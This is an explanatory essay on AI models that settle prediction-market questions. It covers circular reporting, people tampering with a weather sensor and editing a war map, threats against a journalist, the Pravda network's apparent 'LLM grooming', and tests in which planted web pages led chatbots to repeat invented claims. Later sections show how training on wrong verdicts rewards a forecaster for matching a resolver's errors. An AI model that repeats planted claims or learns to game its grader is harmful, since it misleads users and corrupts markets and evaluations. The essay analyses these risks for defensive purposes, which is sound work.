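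On November 15, 2022, AP reported, citing a senior US intelligence official, that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland, a NATO member, and killed two people. Outlets around the world repeated the story. The deaths were real, but AP withdrew the story the next day. The claim had come from a single anonymous official, and the missile was most likely one Ukraine had fired in self-defense. If a resolver had been asked that evening whether a Russian missile had hit a NATO country, it could have found dozens of articles in respectable newspapers, all relying on the same mistaken official. Models with different search tools might well have found different articles and still agreed.

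### Invented facts that newspapers confirmed

Circular reporting is worse than simple copying because a claim eventually seems to confirm itself. In February 2009, shortly before Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg became Germany's economics minister, an anonymous user added "Wilhelm" to his long list of first names on German Wikipedia. Several newspapers, including the tabloid *Bild*, and the website of *Der Spiegel* printed the false name. When Wikipedia's editors asked for a source, somebody cited *Der Spiegel*'s article. This was a decent citation under Wikipedia's verifiability rule, since a well-known publication had printed the name. The prankster later told the story on BILDblog, a site that monitors the German press.

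In 2008 Dylan Breves, an American student, edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that it was also called the "Brazilian aardvark", a name he had made up. British newspapers picked up the name, and Wikipedia's article later cited *The Telegraph* for it. *The New Yorker* reported the joke in 2014. By then so many people had used the name that the claim was arguably no longer false.

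A claim grader that searched for "Brazilian aardvark" in 2013 would have found an encyclopedia, newspapers and books that agreed, and would have labelled the claim "supported". Only the dates would have revealed that the nickname was invented, because Wikipedia's edit history shows that it appeared there before the newspapers used it. An invented nickname does little harm, but a resolver could make the same mistake with an invented resignation.

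### Counting origins instead of articles

A resolver can avoid some of this by counting where reports come from, instead of how many there are:

1. Find who saw, measured or decided the thing that each article describes. A credit such as "AP" or a phrase such as "according to local media" often shows that it wasn't the article's own reporter.
2. Follow links and attributions back to the earliest report, using archived pages if the current ones have changed.
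3. Compare the wording, especially any mistakes. Two reporters can correctly describe the same vote without copying, but they are unlikely to misspell the same senator's name in the same way.
4. Group the articles by origin, and count an article separately only for what its reporter added, such as a new witness or a document.
5. Check whether the origins depend on each other. An agency story and a ministry's press release count as one if the agency relied only on the press release.

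Treating articles as independent when they share a source can greatly overstate the probability that an event happened. Suppose a search finds seven articles about an event with a prior probability of 50%, and each independent report would triple the odds. Treating all seven as independent gives odds of 3⁷ = 2,187 to 1, or more than 99.9%. If five come from one agency and two from one press release, the odds are only 3² = 9 to 1, or 90%. If the agency also relied on the press release, the odds are 3 to 1, or 75%.

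Tracing won't always work, because newspapers don't always credit agencies, and two papers that each cite "a senior official" may have spoken to the same one. When it's unclear whether reports share an origin, a resolver can work out the verdict under both assumptions. If a single origin would be enough to support the verdict, the uncertainty doesn't matter.

Sources can overlap even when question writers chose them for their independence. Of the three organisations whose calls settled Polymarket's 2024 election contract, AP and Fox News used the same large survey of voters, while NBC used a different one. Each organisation had its own team deciding when to call the race, so the three calls were stronger evidence than three copies of one story, but perhaps weaker than three fully separate judgments.

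Checking the original also catches errors that repeated readings miss. *FinVeriQA* (2026) gave a small model 60 passages from company filings and asked it a question about each one five times. With correct passages, the five answers agreed 55% of the time, and the most common answer was right for half of the questions. *FinVeriQA* then changed the key figure in each passage to a plausible wrong one. Agreement rose to 59%, but none of the most common answers was right.

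A check that compared the answers with the altered passage flagged only 35% of the errors, because the wrong figure was in the text. Comparing them with the original passage flagged 77%. That is a best case, because the researchers knew which passage was the original. A stronger model would probably find the figure in a correct passage more often, but it could not detect an alteration from the altered passage alone.

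One original source is sometimes enough. OPM's page on the evening of November 12 was better evidence for settling Polymarket's shutdown contract than any number of articles reporting that the shutdown was over.

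## How can interested parties change the coverage on which a verdict rests?

Relying on one original source works only if nobody has interfered with it. In 2025 and 2026, people apparently tried to influence Polymarket contracts by tampering with a weather sensor, editing a war map and threatening a journalist. Polymarket leaves settlement to people, so no language model settled these bets. But a model would have depended on the same readings, map and article, so most of the danger applies to models too.

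### A thermometer at a Paris airport

Polymarket offers daily contracts on the highest temperature in Paris. Until April 2026 it settled them with readings from a Météo-France weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that the readings jumped by 4°C on the evening of April 6 and by 5°C on the evening of April 15, and that each jump set the day's high. On April 15 the temperature had peaked at 18.8°C and was falling when the reading rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes. Traders had bet about $1.4 million on the two days combined, and each day's total was more than double the usual amount.

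One trader bet $119 that the high on April 15 would pass 18°C and made a profit of $21,398, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). The bet was 20 times larger than the trader's typical wager. If each winning contract paid $1, the trader paid about half a cent for each (119 / 21,517 ≈ 0.0055), so other traders gave the bet almost no chance of winning. DL News found an account less than 30 days old that had won nearly $14,000 by betting $735 on a high of 21°C on April 6.

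The evidence of tampering is strong. No other station in the area recorded the jump on April 15, and humidity at the airport fell sharply at about the same time. Météo-France filed a police complaint that, according to dev.ua, cited physical signs on one of the devices as well as the sensor data. But winning an unlikely bet doesn't prove that the bettor tampered with the sensor, and police were still investigating in late April.

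Polymarket neither cancelled the contracts nor refunded anyone. From April 19 it used a station at another airport, Le Bourget, so the contracts still depended on a single place.

A model that had to use the Charles de Gaulle readings would have reported the false high, which would have been the correct answer under the contract even though the reading was wrong. A model that also checked nearby stations could have noticed the mismatch, as amateur weather watchers did, but it could have annulled the question or passed it to a person only if the criteria allowed that.

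### A front line on a map

The Institute for the Study of War, a think tank in Washington, publishes an interactive map of the war in Ukraine. Polymarket has often used it to settle bets on who controls a town. In November 2025, traders put $1.3 million into a market on whether Russia would take Myrnohrad, in eastern Ukraine. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*, somebody edited the map shortly before the market resolved, so that it showed Russian forces in control of a key intersection. Polymarket paid the winners, although Russia had not taken the town, and by the next morning the edit had disappeared. A few traders stood to make a profit of up to 33,000%, or $330 for every dollar bet.

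In its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025), the institute called the edit "unauthorized and unapproved" and apologised, without mentioning the bets. The next day it removed a researcher's name from its maps. A source told Responsible Statecraft that the institute had fired the researcher, but the institute did not confirm this. None of this shows that the researcher had bet on the outcome.

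The sources disagree about when the map was edited. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reports that the map showed the capture just before 10:48 UTC on November 15, which was 5:48 am in Washington. The Institute for the Study of War says the edit was made on the night of November 15 to 16, so one of the two accounts is probably a day off.

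The false entry lasted for hours at most, so a resolver that waited until the next afternoon would have found no Russian advance on the map. Polymarket's usual challenge period is two hours, and a false entry made at night can easily outlast it. The institute now puts a note on the map while its staff are editing and another once the day's changes are final. Resolution criteria could require the final version, which would at least exclude an edit made secretly overnight.

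An AI resolver might have had trouble reading the map, since FutureSearch's agents struggled with content that loads only after a click. It might then have turned to news reports and correctly concluded that Ukraine still held the town, although its reason would have been the wrong one under the contract. An AI resolver can also compare several maps with little effort. Some traders were already suspicious of the institute's map because on October 29 it had shown Russia holding a railway in the city of Kupiansk when two rival maps did not. The discrepancy could have been an honest disagreement about a confused battle, and traders who lose are quick to suspect fraud.

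The institute told 404 Media that it strongly objects to people using its maps to settle bets. Any source named in a contract may similarly have never agreed to the role, and it may not protect its records against people who would gain from changing them.

### A correspondent in Israel

On March 10, 2026, Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of *The Times of Israel*, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground outside Beit Shemesh, near Jerusalem, and injured nobody. Polymarket had a contract on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. Intercepted missiles did not count, so traders cared a great deal whether the explosion came from a whole missile or the remains of one Israel had shot down. If nobody could confirm a strike within 48 hours, the contract would resolve to No, according to The Washington Post's *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats*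 (2026).

Fabian described what followed in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket* (2026). That day and the next, two strangers emailed him to ask for a correction. One of them claimed that the local council and the ambulance service had already corrected their own reports. Then a forged screenshot appeared on X, in which Fabian seemed to agree that the army had confirmed an interception. A journalist at another outlet also asked him to change the article, on behalf of an acquaintance who turned out to have bet on the contract. The acquaintance had offered that journalist a share of the winnings if Fabian changed it.

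By the weekend the messages had become threats. Someone using the name Haim wrote that if Fabian made them lose $900,000, they would spend at least as much to "finish" him. Haim also mentioned Fabian's parents, siblings and neighbourhood. Fabian told The Washington Post that he had considered changing the report, since the detail hardly mattered to anyone else, but expected the bettors to make more demands. He went to the police instead and published the story. Polymarket condemned the threats and banned the accounts involved.

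The bettors had reason to question Fabian's report, because the army's daily report did not mention a missile strike and an intercepted missile can still cause an explosion on the ground. Fabian had relied on rescue services and footage of the explosion. He later told The Washington Post that he was confident it was a warhead because of the size of the blast and the army's verbal confirmation to him. Anyone may ask a reporter to check a fact, and a correction can improve the record, but the forgery, the offer of money and the threats were attempts to change the report whether or not it was right.

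Traders bet most of the money after the missile had landed and exploded, so they were betting on the verdict. According to The Washington Post's analysis, about $200,000 was at stake at the end of March 10, and traders bet another $7 million over the following days while UMA's token holders argued about the answer. Fabian gives a total of more than $14 million, perhaps because he used a different measure of trading.

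A model that settled the contract on the evening of March 10 would probably have answered Yes. Most of the $7 million would then never have been at stake, and nobody would have had much reason to threaten Fabian days later. A fast verdict can protect reporters in this way, but it also helps someone who makes a false overnight edit, because the publisher has less time to remove it before the contract settles.

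Some people who saw the forged screenshot on X asked Fabian whether it was real, but a model that only reads published text can't ask him. It could check whether the article itself had changed, but a careless model might treat the screenshot as a newer statement from the same reporter and therefore prefer it to the article.

### When does an attack pay?

Somebody who cares only about the average profit will attack a source when

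change in the chance of winning × stake > cost + expected penalty

The stake is the difference between what the attacker has after a win and after a loss. The expected penalty is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the punishment. If we take Haim's $900,000 at face value, raising the chance of winning by ten percentage points would be worth $90,000, and even one point would be worth $9,000, far more than it costs to send emails. An attack can therefore be profitable even if it nearly always fails. It may also be profitable without changing the verdict, because a convincing rumour can move the price long enough for a trader to sell.

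Attackers can increase what they stand to gain by betting more before they act. Long shots suit them especially well because a small bet can win a lot and loses little if the attack fails. The main limit is that heavy buying raises the price and attracts attention.

The penalties for insider trading on these markets used to be small. Responsible Statecraft quotes a *Forbes* contributor who called the legal consequences "virtually non-existent". Enforcement has since increased. NPR's *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases* (2026) reports that by October 2026, Polymarket had hired a former FBI official and investigated "dozens" of bets related to the US midterm elections. A person familiar with the cases told NPR that the company had referred at least two to its regulator. A ban alone won't deter somebody who can open another account under a new name.

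This calculation leaves out attackers who aren't after money. A government may spread a false story because it wants people to believe it, even if no one has bet on it.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that publish pro-Russian stories in dozens of languages. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024. The network has about 150 domains aimed at 49 countries and published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to a NewsGuard report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. It seems to have few human readers, and some researchers think its main purpose is to get false claims into the training data or search results of language models, a tactic they call "LLM grooming".

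NewsGuard tested this in March 2025. It took 15 false stories that the network had spread and asked ten chatbots about each one in three styles, which produced 450 answers. The chatbots repeated the false story in 33.6% of the answers, debunked it in 48.2% and gave no real answer in 18.2%.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) offers a less alarming explanation. A data void is a search topic with few reliable pages, so unreliable ones rank high. If no serious outlet has covered a claim, a chatbot that searches for it may find only the Pravda version, even if nobody set out to deceive chatbots. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure ones, and for including in its count some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

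They ran their own test on April 22, 2025. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, from Manchester and from Bern, four times in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. The links depended heavily on the type of question:

| Type of question | Answers | Answers with a Pravda link |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine | 96 | 0 |
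| Claims taken from NewsGuard's report | 160 | 14 |
| Very specific claims that closely matched Pravda stories | 160 | 20 |

This pattern fits the data-void explanation well. If the network had influenced the models in general, the effect should also have appeared in answers about the well-known claims. But with only 13 questions, Alyukov and colleagues can't rule out that somebody targets particular gaps on purpose. They think it unlikely because the network copies pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not other outlets have covered the topic.

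The two tests disagree less than their headline figures suggest. Riddle Russia argues that the findings are compatible, since propaganda works best where other information is scarce. The style of the questions probably also explains part of the gap. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) asked four chatbots about the war in five languages and found Russian state-attributed sources in 18% of 300 answers. The share was 11% for neutral questions and 24% for questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. Only two links in the study led to the Pravda network.

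Alyukov and colleagues conclude that ordinary users will seldom see such material, because they would have to ask very specific questions about poorly covered topics. That is less reassuring for a resolver, which routinely gets such questions. One question in the study, whether a Russian missile had killed NATO generals in the Ukrainian city of Sumy, would look normal on a forecasting site.

An answer can also mislead a resolver without endorsing the false claim. Of the answers that linked to Pravda sites without endorsing the claim, about a third presented the sites as one side of "conflicting reports". A claim grader could then label a false claim as disputed, and a resolver might delay a verdict that the reliable evidence already supported.

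Some developers now remove the network's pages from their training data, as *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes for one model, but a search tool can still return those pages.

### How newer chatbots handle false stories

Chatbots did better in a test from July 2026. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. Half of the questions were neutral, and half assumed the story was true. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. For example, all six rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. They also failed less often than the first page of ordinary search results. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

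The improvement since 2025 is hard to measure because the stories, questions and scoring all differed. Companies also fix individual failures once somebody points them out. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, those queries no longer produced an AI summary.

In one of the failures, Meta AI was asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, and it attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had never published it. The claim came from a fake *Le Point* video that pro-Russian websites and state media had spread. Six paragraphs down, Meta AI added that it had found no official confirmation. A person might read that far, but a program that reduces the answer to a Yes or No would lose the warning.

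Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are rare. Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones did. Those sources may have misled it, or some stories may just have had little other coverage.

### Pages planted as a test

Other tests measured how easily a new page can change an answer. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an article on his own website that ranked him first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs. It cited a championship he had invented. The article took 20 minutes to write, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), and within a day Gemini, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, but Claude was not. Germain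 told Scientific American, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that his site gets little traffic, so the page did not need a large audience to have this effect.

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) describes a larger test, in which researchers invented ten harmless topics and put one post about each on three public platforms. They then asked ten AI search services three questions per topic every day for a week, which gave 210 answers per topic. The services cited the planted posts in 51.0% of answers about an invented snack shop, 29.5% about a TV show, 22.9% about a toy and 22.4% about a smart-home device. Most of the answers that cited a post also seem to have repeated its invented details. For the snack shop, 100 of the 210 answers did so.

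The services differed widely. Seven of the ten cited the snack shop posts, but only three cited the smart-home device posts. One topic failed completely, apparently because the services misread its name or replaced it with something else. Checking a different service might therefore catch a planted claim, though most of them would have repeated the one about the snack shop.

Producing such pages takes very little work. For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026), ChatGPT-5.2 wrote 56 pages about fabricated claims, each 700 to 1,000 words long, and two people checked them.

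All these tests used topics that almost nobody else had written about, so they are a better guide to questions about a village council, a small company or an incident far from any reporter, where one planted page could easily be the only result. A false page about the winner of a US presidential election would have to compete with thousands of accurate ones. A resolver limited to named outlets would ignore a page on a personal website, but it could still be misled if one of those outlets repeated the claim.

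If a resolver answers No whenever it finds no report, planting a page is mainly a way to get a false Yes. Someone who wants a false No about a reported event has to get the existing report removed or contradicted, usually by pressuring whoever published it. The people who wrote to Fabian had bet on No.

### What manipulation does to the value of a report

Bayes' rule also shows how much damage manipulation can do. In the earlier example, a news site reported 90% of the events that happened and 1% of those that did not, and its report raised the probability of an event from 1% to 48%. Suppose that interested parties manage to plant enough false reports to raise the false-report rate from 1% to 10%. Then

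posterior odds = (1/99) × (0.90/0.10) = 9/99 ≈ 0.09

which is a probability of about 8%. Among 10,000 such questions, the site would still make 90 true reports, but it would now make 990 false ones instead of 99.

A 10% rate would be implausibly high for a good newspaper's coverage as a whole, but it is less implausible for the few questions on which people have bet heavily and a single poorly protected source decides the answer. A source's general record can therefore be a bad guide to its reliability on a particular contract. For example, a weather station may be accurate for years and then give a false reading on the one evening when someone heats it to win a bet.

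Manipulation does the most damage to reports of unlikely events. For an event with a prior probability of 50%, the same change in the false-report rate would have lowered the posterior only from 99% to 90%. Attackers also gain the most from successfully faking reports of unlikely events, so these reports most need checking.

A second source helps a lot if the attacker couldn't manipulate it. Suppose another site, whose false-report rate is still 1%, independently reports the same event. The odds become 0.09 × 90 ≈ 8.2, and the probability rises from 8% to about 89%. A copy of the manipulated report would leave the probability at 8%.

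### Are model judges harder to manipulate?

In an essay for a16z crypto, Andrew Hall proposes fixing the model and its prompt before trading starts. He argues that nobody can bribe a model and that its weights can't change once the contract has committed to them. An attacker would have to corrupt the model's sources or poison its training data long in advance. Hall considers both more costly and uncertain than "bribing an oracle or editing a map".

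Replacing a human judge with a model is a real improvement if the main danger to a contract is that its judge will be bribed or otherwise corrupted. A *Wall Street Journal* analysis found UMA token holders voting on markets they had bet on. A model has no bets to protect and no family that anyone could threaten.

The comparison with editing a map is much weaker, because editing a map corrupts a source. A model told to settle the Myrnohrad contract from the institute's map would have read the same false entry. The same is true of the temperature contracts. Hall partly accepts this. He concedes that an attacker could plant stories in smaller outlets, which he calls the map-editing problem in another form, and he recommends prompts that draw on varied sources rather than one.

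Corrupting sources can also take little work, as Germain showed in 20 minutes. Using a model may make such attacks easier. If the exact model and prompt are published to help traders, an attacker can use them to test false reports on a private copy before publishing anything, which nobody can do with a group of human voters. The attacker still can't be sure what a live search will return when the question is resolved.

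Hall seems right that poisoning a model's training data to win one bet would be slow and uncertain. But slower influence on training data already exists. *State media control influences large language models*, a study published in *Nature* in 2026, found material scripted by the Chinese state in training data, and found that models give more pro-government answers in the languages of countries with less press freedom. The comparison between countries is only a correlation, as Blueprint for Free Speech's *State media control generates regime-friendly chatbot responses* points out, and the researchers believe the influence has so far been unintentional. Committing to a fixed model would keep out later poisoning but preserve whatever bias the model already had.

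People who settle disputes can also be fooled, but they have some defences that a model lacks if it searches once and answers. UMA's voters have at least a day to submit evidence and argue, and they can phone a ministry or write to a reporter. A developer could give the model more time and let it ask a person for help.

Hall's advice to use varied sources would have worked better for some of these contracts than for others. In Paris, nearby weather stations had their own thermometers, and none of them recorded the jump. In the Beit Shemesh case, one of the other articles a resolver might have found, on the website of India's *Economic Times*, quoted Fabian, so it was not an independent source.

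## What do wrong verdicts do to forecast scores, training and markets?

The damage wrong verdicts do to forecast scores, training and market prices depends partly on how many there are, but often more on whether they follow a pattern that a forecaster or trader can learn.

### Random errors

Suppose a resolver gets a share e of its verdicts wrong at random, whether the true answer is Yes or No. Let m be the distance between a forecast and the true outcome, so a forecast of 70% for an event that happened has m = 0.3. If the verdict is correct, the forecast's Brier score is m². If the verdict is wrong, the recorded outcome is at the other end of the scale and the score is (1 − m)². The expected score on that question is

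(1 − e)m² + e(1 − m)² = m² + e − 2em

Averaging over all the questions gives

expected score = B + e − 2eM

B is the forecaster's score with perfect verdicts, and M is the mean absolute error, the average of m. With B = 0.14, M = 0.28 and e = 0.05, the expected score is 0.14 + 0.05 − 0.028 = 0.162.

The e term adds the same amount to every forecaster's score, so only the last term can change a ranking. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, M is exactly twice B, and the formula becomes B(1 − 4e) + e. With 5% of verdicts wrong, the gap between two calibrated forecasters shrinks by a fifth on average, but their order stays the same.

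Random errors in verdicts favour cautious forecasts, so they can change the ranking of two forecasters when one is overconfident. Suppose a bold forecaster always answers 5% or 95% and is on the right side 84% of the time, which gives B = 0.1465 and M = 0.194. A calibrated rival has B = 0.150 and M = 0.300, so the bold forecaster is slightly better when every verdict is correct. With 5% of verdicts wrong, the bold forecaster's expected score is 0.177 and the rival's is 0.170, so the rival ranks first.

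Bosse and colleagues report scores of 0.134 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.149 for GPT-5 and 0.155 for GPT-5 Mini in FutureSearch's test. They estimate an error rate of 4.9%. At that rate, random errors could have put the two GPT-5 models in the wrong order only if GPT-5's mean absolute error was more than 0.06 higher than GPT-5 Mini's. For random errors to have done the same to Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, the difference would have to exceed 0.15.

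One wrong verdict could account for a smaller lead. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model that scored 0.254 on 265 Polymarket questions, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. If the two models' forecasts on one question differed by 30 percentage points, changing that question's verdict would change the gap by 2 × 0.30 / 265 ≈ 0.0023, which is more than the whole lead. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, slightly better than either model, though the questions were hard and the models could not use the market price.

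Wrong verdicts do more damage under the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to the recorded outcome. If a forecaster gives an event a 0.1% chance and the resolver wrongly records Yes, the penalty is 6.9, ten times the penalty for answering 50%. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) assume that true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. They calculate that if a share e of verdicts is wrong, an honest forecaster can improve the expected score by never answering below 2e/(1 + 2e) or above 1/(1 + 2e). With 5% of verdicts wrong, these limits are about 9% and 91%.

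### Errors that lean one way

Resolvers' errors often lean towards No, because a search can miss the report of an event. Let q be the true probability of the event, a the share of true Yes answers that the resolver misses, and b the share of true No answers that it records as Yes. The probability of a Yes verdict is then

v = q(1 − a) + (1 − q)b

A forecaster who reports r has an expected Brier score of

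v(1 − r)² + (1 − v)r² = (r − v)² + v(1 − v)

This is lowest when r equals v. A forecaster rewarded on the verdicts therefore learns to report the probability of a Yes verdict, even if the true probability of the event is different. With q = 0.30, a = 0.10 and b = 0.01, the probability of a Yes verdict is 0.27 + 0.007 = 0.277.

A shift from 30% to 27.7% hardly matters. But in the earlier example of a thinly covered country, where the search found only 40% of the events, the forecaster would learn to forecast 12% when the true probability is 30%. Since the questions name the countries, it can also learn to make this reduction for some countries and not others. More training data would not correct the error, because the forecaster would only learn more precisely which events the resolver misses.

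For very rare events, false Yes verdicts matter more. If an event has a probability of 0.1% and b, the share of No outcomes wrongly judged Yes, is 1%, the forecaster learns to forecast about 1.1%, eleven times the true probability.

If a and b are known, the formula can be reversed:

q = (v − b) / (1 − a − b)

In FutureSearch's results, the five forecasting setups gave Yes an average probability of 37% to 42%, but only 29.2% of the verdicts were Yes. If the resolver had the error rates above, the true share of Yes outcomes would be (0.292 − 0.01)/0.89 ≈ 31.7%. Missed events would then explain only a small part of the gap, so the models probably expected too many events to happen.

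Bosse and colleagues also noticed that questions about whether a big institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolved to No. They plausibly attribute this to institutions being slow. But they also found that obscure bureaucratic events are among the hardest for a resolver to find, so some of these No verdicts may be wrong, and a model trained on them might learn to predict No too often.

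### Training forecasters on the news

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its better attempts. A forecaster trained this way can use only information from before a chosen date, and its reward depends on how close its probability was to the recorded outcome.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, used 10,000 questions that Polymarket had already settled and 100,000 that a program had generated. People write too few forecasting questions for training on a large scale, so researchers have turned to news articles. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, describe how they built one such dataset, OpenForesight:

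1. The model DeepSeek-V3 read about 248,000 articles from five news outlets and wrote up to three questions about each, with answers taken word for word from the article. This produced about 745,000 questions.
2. Another model, Llama-4-Maverick, rejected questions that the article did not clearly answer, which left 40%.
3. It then chose the best question from each article, which left 21%.
4. It rewrote questions that gave away the answer, and a simple text search removed any it had missed. More than 40% of the chosen questions had contained the answer outright.
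5. The team removed questions with numerical answers and those that resolved before 2024. That left 52,183 questions, or 7%.

To check the recorded answers, the team gave a different model each question with its article, and the model produced the recorded answer 95% of the time. The recorded answers therefore usually match the articles, but this check would not catch a false article, because the model would find the same false answer there.

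Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the forecaster worse, perhaps because it learned to look for answers leaked in the questions. Training on 10,000 fully filtered questions worked better than training on 30,000 with only the leaked answers removed. The final 8-billion-parameter model got a better Brier score than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B on 302 new questions.

OpenForesight's questions are mostly open-ended, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by July 17, 2025. On a Yes-or-No question, a model that reasons badly still gets the right answer, and the reward, about half the time. This happens less often with open-ended questions. Each OpenForesight question also starts from something an article reported, so an unreported event is left out of the dataset instead of being wrongly recorded as a No.

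In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) returned to Yes-or-No questions. A program wrote them from news published before a cutoff date, and Gemini 2.5 Flash decided the answers from later news. The team discarded questions it could not resolve with high confidence and trained on 5,120 others. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes a similar method with about 10,000 questions.

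Later systems also train the model to do its own research. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave three small models 500 new questions a day and fetched the answers the next evening with programs written for each source website. The models' forecasts generally improved over eight days. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had a model search for news and forecast the same event on several dates. It turned 1,028 Polymarket events into 3,965 training tasks, so one wrong settlement would affect about four tasks on average.

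The table gives Brier scores before and after training.

| Study | Test questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.215 | 0.190 |
| Turtel and colleagues, 2026 | 500 written and resolved by models | 0.243 | 0.198 |
| Turtel and colleagues, 2026 | 293 from Metaculus | 0.247 | 0.179 |
| Ye and colleagues | 230 events, many with several possible outcomes | 0.731 | 0.626 |

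The last row uses a version of the score for questions with several possible outcomes, on which an even split between the options scored 0.771. The 0.190 in the first row comes from combining seven answers. Thinking Machines used a scale on which 50% forecasts score 0 and perfect ones score 100. Training raised its model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's.

### When the training method distorts the forecasts

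A model can learn the wrong probabilities even if every verdict is correct. A common training method, GRPO, compares several forecasts for the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each forecast's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Ye and colleagues show that this division can change the probability the model learns to report.

Suppose an event has a 30% chance and the model's forecasts cluster closely around 30%. The Brier scores of those forecasts vary in proportion to 0.7 when the event happens and 0.3 when it doesn't. Dividing by this spread gives the rarer outcome too little weight:

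(0.3/0.7) / (0.3/0.7 + 0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.16

Training therefore pulls the model's forecasts towards 16%, and as they fall, the target falls further. Turtel and colleagues saw this effect in 2025. With the division, 39.3% of their model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without it, the share below 10% or above 90% was 7.9%. Thinking Machines also left the division out, as did Ye and colleagues.

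### Leaked answers and missing questions

A forecaster can also get a good score because the questions give away their answers. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A test made in 2025 from resolved questions could include it only if the answer was No, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in one older dataset had resolved early in this way.

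Questions written from news articles tend to be about things that happened. One dataset included a question about whether a body would be found inside a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would ask unless it had happened. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on this dataset's multiple-choice questions without giving it any news. It answered up to 80% correctly, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options.

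Date-restricted searches can also leak information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and restricted the results to before December 2018, the city's virology institute appeared prominently, probably because the pandemic had since made it famous. To avoid such leaks, Chandak and colleagues used monthly news archives instead of search engines, stopping a month before each question resolved.

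Discarding questions without a clear answer can also bias training. In FutureWorld, an average of 35.65% of questions had no answer available at the scheduled time, and Han and colleagues excluded them. Excluding them is harmless if Yes and No answers are equally likely to be missing. But suppose 300 of 1,000 events happen, and the program fails to find the answer for 20% of the events that happen and 42% of those that don't. It would discard about the same share of questions as FutureWorld did, and 37% of the remaining answers would be Yes instead of 30%. The model would learn to overestimate the probability of such events, even though every verdict it trained on was correct.

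### How many wrong labels can training tolerate?

Studies of mathematics and similar tasks disagree about how much wrong labels harm reinforcement learning. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that most models did nearly as well with up to 30% of labels wrong as with clean ones. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that performance dropped measurably when 20–30% of labels were wrong, and it found no error rate that was safe.

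Even the optimistic result may not carry over to verdicts. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out that a wrong label affects training only if the model sometimes gives the answer in that label. If a maths problem's answer is mistakenly recorded as 417, the model may never give that answer, so no attempt would earn a reward. But a wrong verdict on a Yes-or-No question always rewards the forecasts that leaned the wrong way. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) notes that AI-made labels can also have systematic biases, which a test with random errors doesn't measure.

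### When the forecaster and the resolver share a model

Wrong verdicts harm training most when the forecaster can predict them because it would make the same mistakes. For example, if the model that misread "Star" in Kota's Taylor Swift question had also written the forecasts, it could have misread the criteria in the same way when forecasting and been rewarded for it.

Suppose that on some questions the correct answer has an 80% chance of being Yes, but the resolver misreads the question and answers Yes only 30% of the time. By the formula above, a forecaster that reads the question correctly and forecasts 80% has an expected score of (0.8 − 0.3)² + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.46. One that shares the misreading and forecasts 30% has a better expected score, 0.21. Training on these verdicts would therefore push the forecaster towards the misreading and make it worse at predicting the event, even as its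 score improved.

FutureSearch's test has this weakness, because Gemini 3 Pro was both the main resolver and the best-scoring forecaster. In the example, the misreading gives an advantage of 0.25 on each question it affects, so affecting 6% of the questions would produce Gemini 3 Pro's whole 0.015 lead over GPT-5. Only about 3% of all verdicts would have to be wrong, which is within the range that Bosse and colleagues estimated. This scenario is extreme, and some evidence is against it. Gemini 2.5 Pro comes from the same company but scored worse than both GPT-5 models, and Gemini 3 Pro was the newest model in the test, so it may have been the best forecaster.

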